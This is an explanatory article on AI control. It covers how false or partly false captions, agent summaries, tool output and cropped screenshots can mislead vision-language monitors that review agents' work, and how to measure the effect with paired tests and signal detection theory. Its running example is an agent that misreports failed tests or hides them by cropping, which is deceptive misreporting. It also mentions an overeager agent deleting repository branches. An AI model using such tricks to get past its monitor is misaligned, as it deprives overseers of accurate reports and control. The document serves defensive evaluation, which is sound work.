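# Misleading captions and framing text as an attack on AI monitors that inspect evidence

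## What the monitor reads and how text can mislead it

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or using a website. Agents make mistakes and sometimes go beyond their instructions, so the people who run them may use a second AI model, the monitor, to review an agent's actions or results and either flag them or let them pass. The monitor judges from evidence, meaning the record of what happened, such as a screenshot, a log, a code change or camera footage. It usually also receives accompanying text, meaning any words that arrive with the evidence, such as a caption, a summary, an explanation, a comment or a tool report. The agent under review may have written some of this text.

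Suppose a company asks an agent to update its online booking service. The agent edits the code, installs the new version on a test server and takes a screenshot of the test results. It submits the screenshot with a summary saying that all tests passed, but the screenshot shows two failed tests in red rows. The monitor receives the company's request, the summary and the screenshot, and must decide whether the update may go live. It should flag the update. If it approves the update instead, it has either missed the two red rows or given the summary more weight than the screenshot.

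The control protocol determines which actions are reviewed, who reviews them and what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working protocol for a programming agent. Users had been accepting 93% of the agent's permission requests, so Anthropic gave most of the approving to a monitor. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to the monitor, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. When the monitor refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system brings in a human. This monitor reads only text, so the booking company's monitor, which also has to inspect a picture, needs some extra components.

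### How a picture and a sentence become one sequence

A monitor that reads screenshots is normally a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on a small open model, describes how its model processes an image. The model first cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a neural network with about 1.8 billion parameters, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The model then merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one visual token, so an image of 448 × 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches and then 256 tokens. A last layer projects these tokens into the space the language model uses for words, where every vector has 6,656 numbers.

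Converting text to vectors takes fewer steps than converting images. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 202,000, and the model looks up a vector for each piece, of the same length as the image vectors. The word and image vectors then form a single sequence. Positional information preserves their order and, according to *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026), roughly preserves the image's two-dimensional layout.

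*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models use a separately pretrained image encoder, while some recent ones train the encoder together with the language model or drop it and feed in the image patches directly. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) also covers models that consult the image through cross-attention, a separate set of connections from the text to the image. These choices affect how well a model sees, but none of these designs records who produced the image or the text.

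In the booking example, the decisive evidence is a tiny part of the screenshot. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6 Astra covers an image with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels needs 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches. A red "failed" label 60 pixels wide and 20 high touches at most six patches, so the two failures occupy at most twelve. Patch counts don't determine how much weight a model gives to something, and a good model can find a small red label. But the agent has also stated the opposite in plain words right beside the evidence of failure.

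The sequence then passes through the layers of a transformer, where each token draws information from others. In the models that Brown and colleagues trained, each text token can attend to every token before it, image tokens included. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give the strength of the link between tokens *i* and *j* in simplified form as

$$a_{ij} = \frac{h_i^{\top} h_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

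where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the current vectors of the two tokens and $d$ is their length. The formula has a place for content and no place for origin. The model turns these strengths into weights $\alpha_j$ and adds up what it has gathered. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split such a sum into a trusted and an untrusted part. For the booking monitor, at the point where it is about to write its verdict, the split would look like this, with $W$ a matrix of learned numbers:

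$$\tilde{h}_{\text{verdict}} = \sum_{j \in \text{screenshot}} \alpha_j W h_j \; + \sum_{j \in \text{summary}} \alpha_j W h_j \; + \sum_{j \in \text{other text}} \alpha_j W h_j$$

All three sums end up in the same vector. A false sentence in the summary enters it the same way a true one does, without any special technique.

### Why nothing in the sequence reliably marks the author

Most research on this gap concerns prompt injection, in which a model treats text inside the material it is reading as an instruction to follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who has a language model score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. Older software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but David C argues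 that a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so marking a passage as data makes an attack harder without ruling it out.

A token's position in the sequence and the markers around it might seem to identify who wrote it. Position is unreliable because an application may put anybody's words in any given place. Markers include delimiters around a passage and the role tags that chat models use to separate the user's messages from tool output. Pant and colleagues point out that delimiters are tokens, which an attacker can imitate. Role tags are harder to forge because the provider's software inserts them, but models may not rely on them much. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four open models, using identical text inside different role tags so that the classifiers could learn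 only the effect of the tag. They then put messages written in the style of a user inside tool tags. The classifiers still assigned these messages to the user with a probability of 76–88%, which shows that the style of the text had more influence than its tag. The four models are mid-sized and the test used only typed text, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models or to images.

Pant and colleagues also prove a limit. Suppose somebody tries to tell from a model's internal state whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, with trusted and untrusted text equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

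$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted text produce entirely separate internal states and 0 if the states have the same distribution. The word "passed" starts from the same vector whoever typed it, so at the input the error cannot be zero. For deeper layers, where context has shaped the vectors, the overlap is an assumption of the proof. What the theorem excludes is a guarantee; a particular model may still be right nearly always. It also leaves out systems that enforce separation by construction, for instance with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or with an outside program that makes the final decision.

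Zhang and colleagues try to build the missing marker into the model. Their application labels every token with one of four origins (operator, assistant, user, external content), and the modified transformer uses the label when it computes attention. In their tests, injected instructions then almost never succeeded. The design solves only part of a monitor's problem. The label records the channel through which text came in, so the agent's summary, a test log and a stranger's comment inside that log could all count as external content. The design is also meant to stop external text from acting as an instruction, so the monitor would still have to weigh claims in that text, such as "All tests passed."

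### The routes from text to verdict

The simplest way to mislead a monitor is with a false caption or statement, as in the booking example. The text then contradicts the image, which is called a cross-modal conflict. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, all since superseded, on such conflicts, and many of them followed the text. Some of the cases were web pages whose code named one brand while the screenshot showed another. Deng, Cao and colleagues note that a phishing site can easily put a false name in its code. A monitor that receives page code alongside a screenshot is exposed to the same trick.

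An explanation, by contrast, can mislead the monitor without denying anything in the picture. The agent might acknowledge the two red rows and give a reason why they do not count. The monitor can see the rows and still let the update pass, because the text has changed what they seem to mean. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by varying only the explanation while keeping the image, the question and the proposed answer fixed. Ordinary explanations were enough to change verdicts.

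Misleading words can also appear inside the evidence. For example, a test page could have a success banner above a list that shows two failures. Putting such words into an image so that a model reads them instead of judging what the image shows is called a typographic attack. If the words are an instruction and the model follows it, the attack is also a prompt injection. A monitor cannot ignore all text in images, because a page of test results is mostly text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that six models nearly always followed an instruction given only as a picture, but usually followed the typed instruction when a typed and a pictured one conflicted. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) found that training models on typed examples to rank their sources carries over only partly to pictures of text.

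Reports from tools can also mislead a monitor. A test runner may report success even though two tests failed, because somebody long ago marked them as optional. No one has lied, and the message seems neutral because it comes from a program. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of models that audit code with the help of automatic analysers, notes that these analysers often raise alarms about sound code and report safeguards that do not exist.

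The agent can mislead the monitor without writing anything false, by choosing what evidence to show. It might crop the screenshot above the first red row and write, truthfully, that every test in the picture passed. It might also take the screenshot before the last tests have finished. Even in a complete screenshot, the failures can be too small to read. At OpenAI's "high" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 2,500 patches per image and shrinks anything larger. A full-page screenshot of 1,920 × 9,600 pixels would need 18,000 patches, so it would shrink to a little over a third of its width and height, and 14-pixel letters would end up about five pixels tall. OpenAI lists small text among the model's weak points and recommends a setting that preserves the original size where fine detail matters.

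### Who could have written or altered each item

Since the sequence does not carry reliable information about authors, whoever builds the monitor has to work it out beforehand, item by item.

| Item | Who normally produces it | Who else could have written or altered it |
|---|---|---|
| User request | The person who set the task | Another agent that passed the task on; anyone whose text the user pasted in |
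| Agent summary | The agent | Outsiders whose words the agent copied from a page, file or message |
| Tool output | The tool's program | The agent, which picks the command and its settings; authors of any file or web page that the tool prints |
| File name | Whoever saved the file, often the agent | Anyone who can rename or upload files |
| Code comment | The programmer or agent who wrote the code | Earlier contributors; authors of copied code; anyone who can propose a change |
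| Screenshot | The browser or operating system | The agent, which picks the page, the moment and the crop; people whose text appears on the page; anyone who can edit the image file |
| Footage | The camera and its recording software | People in view who hold up signs or move objects; whoever aims the camera, adds overlay text or selects the frames |

In the booking example, the agent influenced everything except the request, and even a request can mislead a monitor. Anthropic describes agents that delegate part of a job to a second agent. In the second agent's session, the first agent's order appears as the user message, so the task looks fully authorised even if no human asked for it. Anthropic therefore runs its monitor at the moment of delegation, while the order is still recognisable as an agent's choice. A real user's words can also mislead the monitor. On 52 real actions in which the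 agent had overstepped, Anthropic's monitor let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the monitor had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as consent to more than it covered.

OpenAI's models do not process an image's original file name, but a name can still reach a model if other software puts it in the prompt. *SCAD* (2026) documents an agent system whose software inserts each image's path just before the image, so a name that asserts a result works like a caption. Video can also mislead a monitor through the choice of frames. Muse Glimmer takes in video as a sequence of frames, so whoever selects them decides which parts of the footage the monitor sees.

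### Deception, honest error and planted text

The agent's false sentence about the tests could have three causes. The agent may mean to deceive, for example because the update serves a goal it is pursuing. It may be mistaken because it looked at the results of an earlier run or misread the page. Or an outsider may have planted the claim in a file or on a web page, and the agent repeated it in good faith.

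Anthropic gives a similar list for dangerous actions and adds the overeager agent, which understands the goal and tries to help but does more than the user would approve. Its internal incident log includes several examples, such as an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. The list also includes a misaligned model with its own goals, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it published the post. Anthropic writes that the defence in every case is to block the action.

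The same reasoning holds for a monitor that inspects evidence, because it only has to determine whether the tests passed. Two rows in the results are red whether the agent is honestly mistaken, lying, or repeating a planted claim, and the text the monitor reads may be identical in all three cases. A defence that looks for signs of bad intent would do worse, because an honestly mistaken agent writes a summary that contains none. The cause does affect how persuasive the text is, since someone who wants to get past the monitor can keep rewording it until it works, and builders should test against that. The cause also matters after the monitor flags the update, because an honest agent can fix the two failures and try again, a deceptive one should lose its access, and a planted claim calls for a search of the files it came from. The company can work out which case it is while the update is on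 hold.

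## Measuring whether the text changed the verdict

If the booking company's monitor approves the update with the two failed tests, that one verdict doesn't show whether the agent's summary caused it. To find out, the company has to show the monitor many screenshots, each with and without the agent's summary. This paired test compares each case with itself, so a difference in the verdicts can't come from one set of cases being harder than the other.

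### Five versions of every case

Comparing "summary" with "no summary" leaves several possible explanations for a change in verdict. The monitor may become more lenient whenever the prompt is longer or contains fluent text about software tests. In the full design, the company therefore runs five versions of each case, for both violations and harmless cases. JUPE, Cai and colleagues' benchmark for explanations, uses a similar set.

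| Text shown with the evidence | In the booking example | What the version rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the request and the screenshot | That the monitor would have given the same verdict anyway |
| True text | A summary that reports the test results correctly | That the monitor ignores or distrusts all text |
| False text | A summary that reports the opposite | That the monitor judges from the screenshot alone |
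| Empty filler | A few sentences about a careful review, with no result | That any added words would have the same effect |
| Text from another case | The summary of a different update | That any fluent, detailed summary would have the same effect |

The test needs harmless cases because a monitor that flags everything would catch every violation. Harmless cases also help show how summaries affect the monitor in practice. Agents usually report success, and "All tests passed" is false for a violation but true for a harmless case. To imitate normal operation, the company should therefore combine the results for false text on violations with those for true text on harmless cases. The other two combinations are true text on violations, where the agent honestly reports a failure, and false text on harmless cases, where it mistakenly reports one.

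Results with text from another case are harder to interpret, because the mismatch can itself look suspicious. In JUPE, such text pushed all 14 judges towards rejection. If false text makes the company's monitor more lenient and text from another case makes it stricter, the leniency depends on the false text fitting the case. The empty filler is a better test of how extra words alone affect the verdict.

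The company should also check that its false text is clear enough to mislead on its own. Deng and colleagues did this by removing the pictures. On one set of questions about photographs, GPT-4o answered 90% correctly from the true text alone, 18% from the false text and 19% from unrelated text. If the false summary alone doesn't mislead a monitor, a test with the screenshot added will reveal little about how the monitor handles conflicts between text and image.

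A monitor's verdict can change between runs even when its input is identical. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran every prompt three times on five language models. MiniMax M2.5 changed its decision between identical runs for 16.8% of the prompts, and two Claude Opus models did so for about 1%. Running the version without text at least twice shows how often a monitor's verdict changes this way.

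### Separating discriminability from the threshold

For each version, the test measures the hit rate *H*, which is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Text can lower *H* by making violations look more like harmless cases or by raising the monitor's threshold for flagging anything. Signal detection theory separates these two effects.

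The theory treats each verdict as the result of a suspicion score. Harmless cases have scores that form a bell curve, violations have scores that form a second bell curve further up, and the monitor flags every case above a threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, give the formulas:

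$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function *z* takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so *z*(0.50) = 0. Similarly, *z*(0.80) = 0.84 and *z*(0.10) = −1.28. The function is infinite at 0 and 1, so the hit rate of a monitor that catches everything needs a correction. Düvel and Kopiez replace a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*k*), where *k* is the number of cases, so 100 hits out of 100 becomes 0.995.

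A higher *c* means fewer flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same sign convention for language models that decide whether to act. Cai and colleagues count acceptance as the "yes" answer, so text that makes a judge more lenient lowers their *c* but raises the *c* used here.

The next table uses invented numbers for a monitor that reviews 10,000 actions, 100 of which are violations. In the middle column, every action comes with an ordinary success summary. In the last column, the agent adds specially crafted text only to violations, and the harmless actions keep summaries that have no effect on the monitor.

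| | No text | Success summary everywhere | Crafted text on violations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate *F* | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| *c* | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Missed violations | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| False alarms | 990 | 396 | 990 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 95.7% | 89.8% |

When every action comes with a success summary, the monitor misses 35 violations instead of 20, but its accuracy rises by almost six points. There are 99 harmless actions for every violation, so the 594 false alarms that disappear outweigh the 15 extra misses. A monitor that never flagged anything would have even higher accuracy, at 99%. Where violations are common, accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model that judges earthquake or other structural damage to buildings, notes that if a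 test contains many unsafe buildings, a model that flags more readily can gain accuracy even while it gets worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

Because d′ has hardly changed, moving the threshold can undo the shift in the middle column. If the monitor gives each action a suspicion score, the company can lower the score at which it flags until *F* is back at 0.10, and *H* then returns to 0.80. The summaries prevent 594 false alarms but add 15 misses, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 40 times as harmful as a false alarm.

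A monitor that answers only "flag" or "pass" has no score to adjust, so the company has to change the monitor's instructions instead. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested one way to do this by telling models what share of the texts they were judging was AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion *c* in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards more "AI" answers, while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Changing the order of the answer options also shifted *c*. A measured criterion therefore applies only to a particular model with a particular prompt, and the company has to measure it again whenever it edits the prompt.

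Text can also make a monitor stricter. Chen and colleagues had their five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied only the account of how an assistant had arrived at each recommendation. As the accounts became more elaborate, the models rejected more of the correct recommendations, and *F* rose from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ did not fall, and *c* moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The hit rate stayed above 99% because the models could always see a review that exposed the error. The experiment therefore does not show how such accounts affect verdicts when the error is hard to find.

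### A loss that no threshold repairs

In the last column of the table, the crafted text moves violations closer to harmless actions, and d′ falls to 1.67. The company can still lower the threshold until the monitor catches 80 of the 100 violations, but *F* then rises to about 0.20, which means about 2,000 false alarms instead of 990. To restore the original performance, the company has to weaken the effect of the text or give the monitor better evidence.

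A test can easily hide this loss if the company adds the crafted text to the harmless cases too. The text may make those cases look more innocent as well and lower *F* to 0.04, so the result will look like the repairable case. But an agent with something to hide has no reason to put its best arguments into harmless work. The company should therefore measure *H* on violations with crafted text and *F* on harmless cases with ordinary text. Adding crafted text to both is still useful for finding out what a kind of text does in general.

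The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small language models answering factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. In the two models trained to follow instructions, the curve for harmless noise was often only about 0.6 times as wide as the curve for the signal. If the invented monitor had curves like these, a threshold change alone that lowered *F* from 0.10 to 0.04 would leave *H* at 0.71. *H* in the table is 0.65, so the summaries would have done some damage that the steady d′ does not show, and restoring the old false-alarm rate would raise *H* only to 0.75.

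If the monitor rates its suspicion on a scale, the company can calculate *H* and *F* at every possible threshold and compare the whole curves with and without text. If the company can't do this, it should move the threshold and measure both rates again before relying on the repair.

### The text preference ratio

Hit and false-alarm rates show how much damage the text does. Deng and colleagues measure something narrower, which is how often a model sides with the text when text and image disagree. They ask each question with the image alone, with the text alone and with both. A conflict is a case in which the first two answers differ. The text preference ratio is then

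$$\text{TPR} = \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{image}}}$$

where $n_{\text{text}}$ is the number of conflicts in which the final answer matches the text-only answer, and $n_{\text{image}}$ the number in which it matches the image-only answer. If a model follows the text in 30 of 100 conflicts, follows the image in 50 and gives some other answer in 20, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The 20 other answers do not count. A monitor that can only flag or pass has no third answer, so its ratio is simply the share of conflicts in which it follows the text.

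A high ratio isn't always bad. If a monitor misreads the screenshot but then relies on an accurate report of two failures, it reaches the right verdict by following the text. The company should therefore report the ratio separately for true and false text. It should also compare monitors carefully, because each monitor's own answers determine which cases count as conflicts, so two ratios may be calculated from quite different cases.

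### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the company runs the monitor on 100 violations, with and without false text, and misses rise from 20 to 35 when the text is present. The text might have turned 20 flags into passes and 5 passes into flags, leaving the other 75 verdicts the same. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 25 verdicts that changed. It calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if changes in both directions were equally likely.

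Statisticians disagree about which version of the test to use. Düvel and Kopiez recommend the exact version. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios and found the exact one too cautious, so it misses real differences. They favour a small modification called the mid-*p* test, whose false positive rate never exceeded the permitted 5% in their scenarios. This makes it better for a test set of moderate size. For a split of 20 to 5, it gives *p* = 0.0025, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

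The size of the effect is much less certain. Let δ be the rise in the miss rate and ψ the share of verdicts that changed in either direction. The standard error that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses for paired comparisons then becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\psi - \delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 - 0.15^2}{100}} = 0.0477$$

The 95% confidence interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.0477, or 5.7 to 24.3 percentage points. The booking company might tolerate the lower end, but the upper end would more than double its misses. For changes in d′ and *c*, the company can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole cases at random, keeping each case's verdicts together, and recalculates the measure for each redraw. The software library in *evalci* (2026) offers McNemar's test and a bootstrap interval for the paired difference in a rate.

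Turning the formula round gives the number of violations needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given rise at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\psi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

| Rise in the miss rate | Violations needed if no verdict changes from pass to flag | Violations needed if 5% change from pass to flag |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 45 | 80 |
| 10 points | 71 | 150 |
| 5 points | 150 | 464 |
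| 2 points | 385 | 2,347 |

The company won't know ψ in advance, but it can set limits on it. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, ψ is at least the difference between the two hit rates and is highest when the paired verdicts are unrelated. For hit rates of 0.80 and 0.65, the limits are 15% and 41%, which correspond to 45 and 136 violations. A small pilot run will narrow the range.

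These figures are for violations only. If one action in a hundred is a violation, the company would have to collect 8,000 ordinary actions to find 80, so it will normally have to build most of its violations on purpose. If it builds several variants of one incident, they add less information than the same number of separate incidents. To correct for this, Kotawala multiplies the required number by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of cases in each group of related cases and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similarly the text affects cases in the same group. With five variants per incident and an ICC of 0.3, the 80 violations become 176. Repeated runs of one case are also related, so Chen and colleagues treated their 19 tasks, not their 4,551 judgments, as the independent units.

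Comparing four kinds of text with the version without text also raises the chance of a false positive. If the company divides the 5% significance level by four to compensate, it needs about 42% more cases. Even then, the results apply only to the texts it tried, and an adaptive attacker will keep looking for a more effective one.

### Violations the monitor catches without text

An average over all violations can hide two different problems. For example, 100 violations might consist of 60 with large red rows, all of which the monitor catches without text, and 40 with tiny print, of which it catches 20. Adding false text then lowers the number caught from 80 to 65. If all 15 new misses are among the tiny-print cases, the monitor probably relies on the text when it can't read the screenshot, and a sharper image may solve the problem. If they are among the large red rows, the text has overridden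 evidence the monitor could read, so sharpening the image won't help.

The company should therefore test the easy violations as a separate set. Cai and colleagues did something similar with 70 questions that all, or all but one, of their screening models could answer. An easy set also needs fewer cases. Because the monitor already flags nearly everything in it, hardly any verdict can change from pass to flag. The smaller numbers in the table then apply, and 150 cases, rather than 464, are enough to detect a rise of five points.

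The company must choose the easy cases from one run and measure the baseline on another. Suppose a monitor has an 80% chance of catching each violation on any run. If the company keeps only the violations that the monitor caught once and runs them again without text, the monitor will miss about 20% of them. If the company had added text to the second run and used the first as the baseline, it would have blamed the text for all of those misses.

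## Captions that contradict the picture

The booking company's agent writes that all tests passed, but its screenshot shows two failures. Researchers have mostly studied such conflicts with simpler material. They show a model an image, ask a question the image answers, and add a false statement. The share of answers that change roughly indicates how often a false summary would make a monitor overlook a failure it can see.

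### Ten models in early 2025

Deng and colleagues published an early comparison in March 2025. They had ten models answer 1,000 questions each about photographs, documents and mathematical figures, and name the brand shown on 2,500 web pages. For the questions, GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description of each image, and either one was enough to answer the question without the image. They used random Wikipedia passages as irrelevant text. All the text came with a warning that it might contain errors, so the results include the effect of a mild defence.

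Irrelevant passages did little harm, and true descriptions helped. On photographs, the small open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79% of the questions correctly without text, 79% with an irrelevant passage, 92% with a true description and 29% with a false one. Results varied widely between models, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten models.

| Model | Documents, image alone | Documents, false description | Web pages, screenshot alone | Web pages, false name in the code |
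|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0 | 84.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 73.6 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4 | 38.2 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 57.5 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.0 | 38.4 | 87.4 | 41.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6 | 10.0 | 78.6 | 55.3 |

Accuracy on the image alone was a poor guide to how well a model resisted false text. Qwen2-VL-7B read documents better than any of the other nine models, yet its accuracy fell 33 points when the descriptions were false, while Claude Sonnet's fell about two. Resistance also depended on the task. The text preference ratio on documents was 3% for Claude Sonnet and 18% for GPT-4o, but it rose to 29% and 49% on mathematical figures. So a monitor that resists false text on easy screenshots may still be misled on difficult ones.

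The web-page task comes closest to a monitor's work. A phishing detector that reads both a page's code and its screenshot identifies the brand the page imitates, then checks whether the page's address belongs to that brand. Deng and colleagues inserted the name of a non-existent brand into the page code. A detector that accepted this name would have no official address to compare. Molmo-7B-D then named the right brand less than half as often as before, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did as well as they did with the screenshot alone.

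I would be careful about applying that last result to the booking company. The altered code probably still contained true information about the brand, since GPT-4o scored slightly higher with it than with no code. A logo is also large and familiar. By contrast, the agent's summary contains no true clue about the failures, and the red labels that contradict it are small.

### False claims from the user

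Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, ran 11 models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that every model got right. They then gave the models a user message arguing for the wrong option that the models had, on average, found most plausible. After one such message, mean accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

Here too, the models varied widely around the mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its correct answers and GPT-4o kept 69.9%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 27.4% and GPT-4o mini 16.3%. Three more rounds of persuasion had less effect than the first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still kept 79.4% after the fourth.

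There are two reasons not to treat 51.7% as a monitor's accuracy. First, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so they had to answer without working through the conflict. Second, the false claim came from the user, so a model could defer to the user even if it had read the image correctly and was not convinced by the claim.

The results suggest that deference played a large part in at least two models. The messages came in four styles: plain repetition of the false answer, an argument about what the image shows, a claim to expertise, and emotional language. GPT-4o kept 80–87% of its answers against the last three styles, but only 26% against plain repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 91–94% against the last three and 62% against repetition. Repetition contains no information about the image, so it's hard to explain this pattern as a mistake in weighing evidence. Most of the open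 models did worst against arguments, which seems the more worrying failure for people building monitors.

The experiment also compares answers before and after a hostile message, without a neutral message as a control. Some models change their answer when asked again, and the 48-point drop includes that effect. A company could get a cleaner figure for its own monitor by labeling the summary as the agent's, leaving reasoning on, and including the empty filler from the five-version design.

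### Captions that are only partly false

In both of these experiments, the text pushed a single wrong answer. An agent's summary is more likely to be right about most things and wrong about one. Oamen, Osei and colleagues tested something closer to this in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), using SciFigBench, a benchmark of bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. They added two or three plausible but false claims to the captions of 100 figures and left the rest of each caption accurate. Eight models described the figures, and GPT-4o checked each false claim against the descriptions. A model's resistance is the share of false claims on which its description followed the image rather than the caption.

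| Model | Resistance to false claims | Description quality, no caption | Description quality, partly false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 89.6 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 60.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.30 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
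| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.05 | 59.5 | 61.7 |

Phi-4 repeated nearly everything the caption claimed. The two strongest models let through about one false claim in nine. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted false captions better than the 30-billion-parameter one.

All eight models, including Phi-4, got higher quality scores (on a scale of 0 to 100) for descriptions written with a partly false caption than for those written with no caption. The score counts omissions as well as errors, and the true parts of the caption helped the models mention things they would have left out. If the booking company grades its monitor's reports for general quality, it may therefore conclude that agent summaries help. They may well help with everything except the two failed tests, so the company has to score the monitor separately on the decisive fact.

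SciFigBench also includes questions containing a number that differs from the chart's value by 20–30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.91 on these and GPT-5.2 scored 0.75, so GPT-5.2 was easier to mislead through the question than through the caption. When Oamen and colleagues blurred a label beyond recovery and asked about it, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it could not read the label in 71% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8%. It is risky to give a confident summary to a monitor that doesn't report when it can't read the evidence, because nobody will learn that its verdict had no visual basis.

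### How far the weakness has shrunk

There do not seem to be any published tests of false captions on GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The strongest models with published results are somewhat older, and those results conflict.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 499 images that defy common sense, with questions that invite the ordinary answer and false text that supports it. GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions correctly from the image alone and 7.9% with the false text, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the image. The other five models improved when the false text was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, rose from 8.6% to 52.3%.

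I doubt that false text improved these models' perception. Only the prompt with text told them to rely on the image, so the two prompts differed in more than the false text. Lai and Huang suggest that text can also help a model organise visual information, and a description of the ordinary scene might draw attention to the odd detail. The same kind of false text lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1% on 499 ordinary photographs, which agree with common sense.

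Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false text in the main experiment. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o rewrite it for 100 of the unusual images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. A difference that large from changing the writer model is a concern for anyone building a test set. If the booking company uses one model to write all its false summaries, the results may not hold for an agent that runs on another model, or for the same agent after an update.

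The most recent results come from *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). *MM-SystemOneBias* tested five general vision-language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, and eight decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each one. Several of the tasks resemble a monitor's work. In one, the model judges whether a web agent completed its task from the last three screenshots of the agent's session.

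A single short false description of something visible turned 33% of the general models' correct answers into errors, and 19% of the decision models'. For the decision models, the share of correct answers that switched to the false one depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|
| Finding defects in manufactured products | 43% |
| Judging whether a robot succeeded | 23% |
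| Checking images against a safety policy | 17% |
| Two tasks with screenshots | 11–12% |
| Classifying documents | 8% |

If the screenshot figure applied to violations, a monitor with a hit rate of 0.80 would drop to about 0.71. Most of these models are small and open, and all answered without reasoning first, so a large model that reasons would probably do better. Across tasks, the models resisted misleading captions best when the evidence was readable pages and worst when they had to notice a small flaw in an object.

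Li, Wang and colleagues also varied the supposed source of a wrong conclusion. The decision models changed 13% of their correct answers when the conclusion was attributed to a previous system, 17% when it was attributed to a user and 29% when it was attributed to a tool. So deference to users is only part of the problem, and an agent's claim could gain weight if the software around the monitor presents it as tool output.

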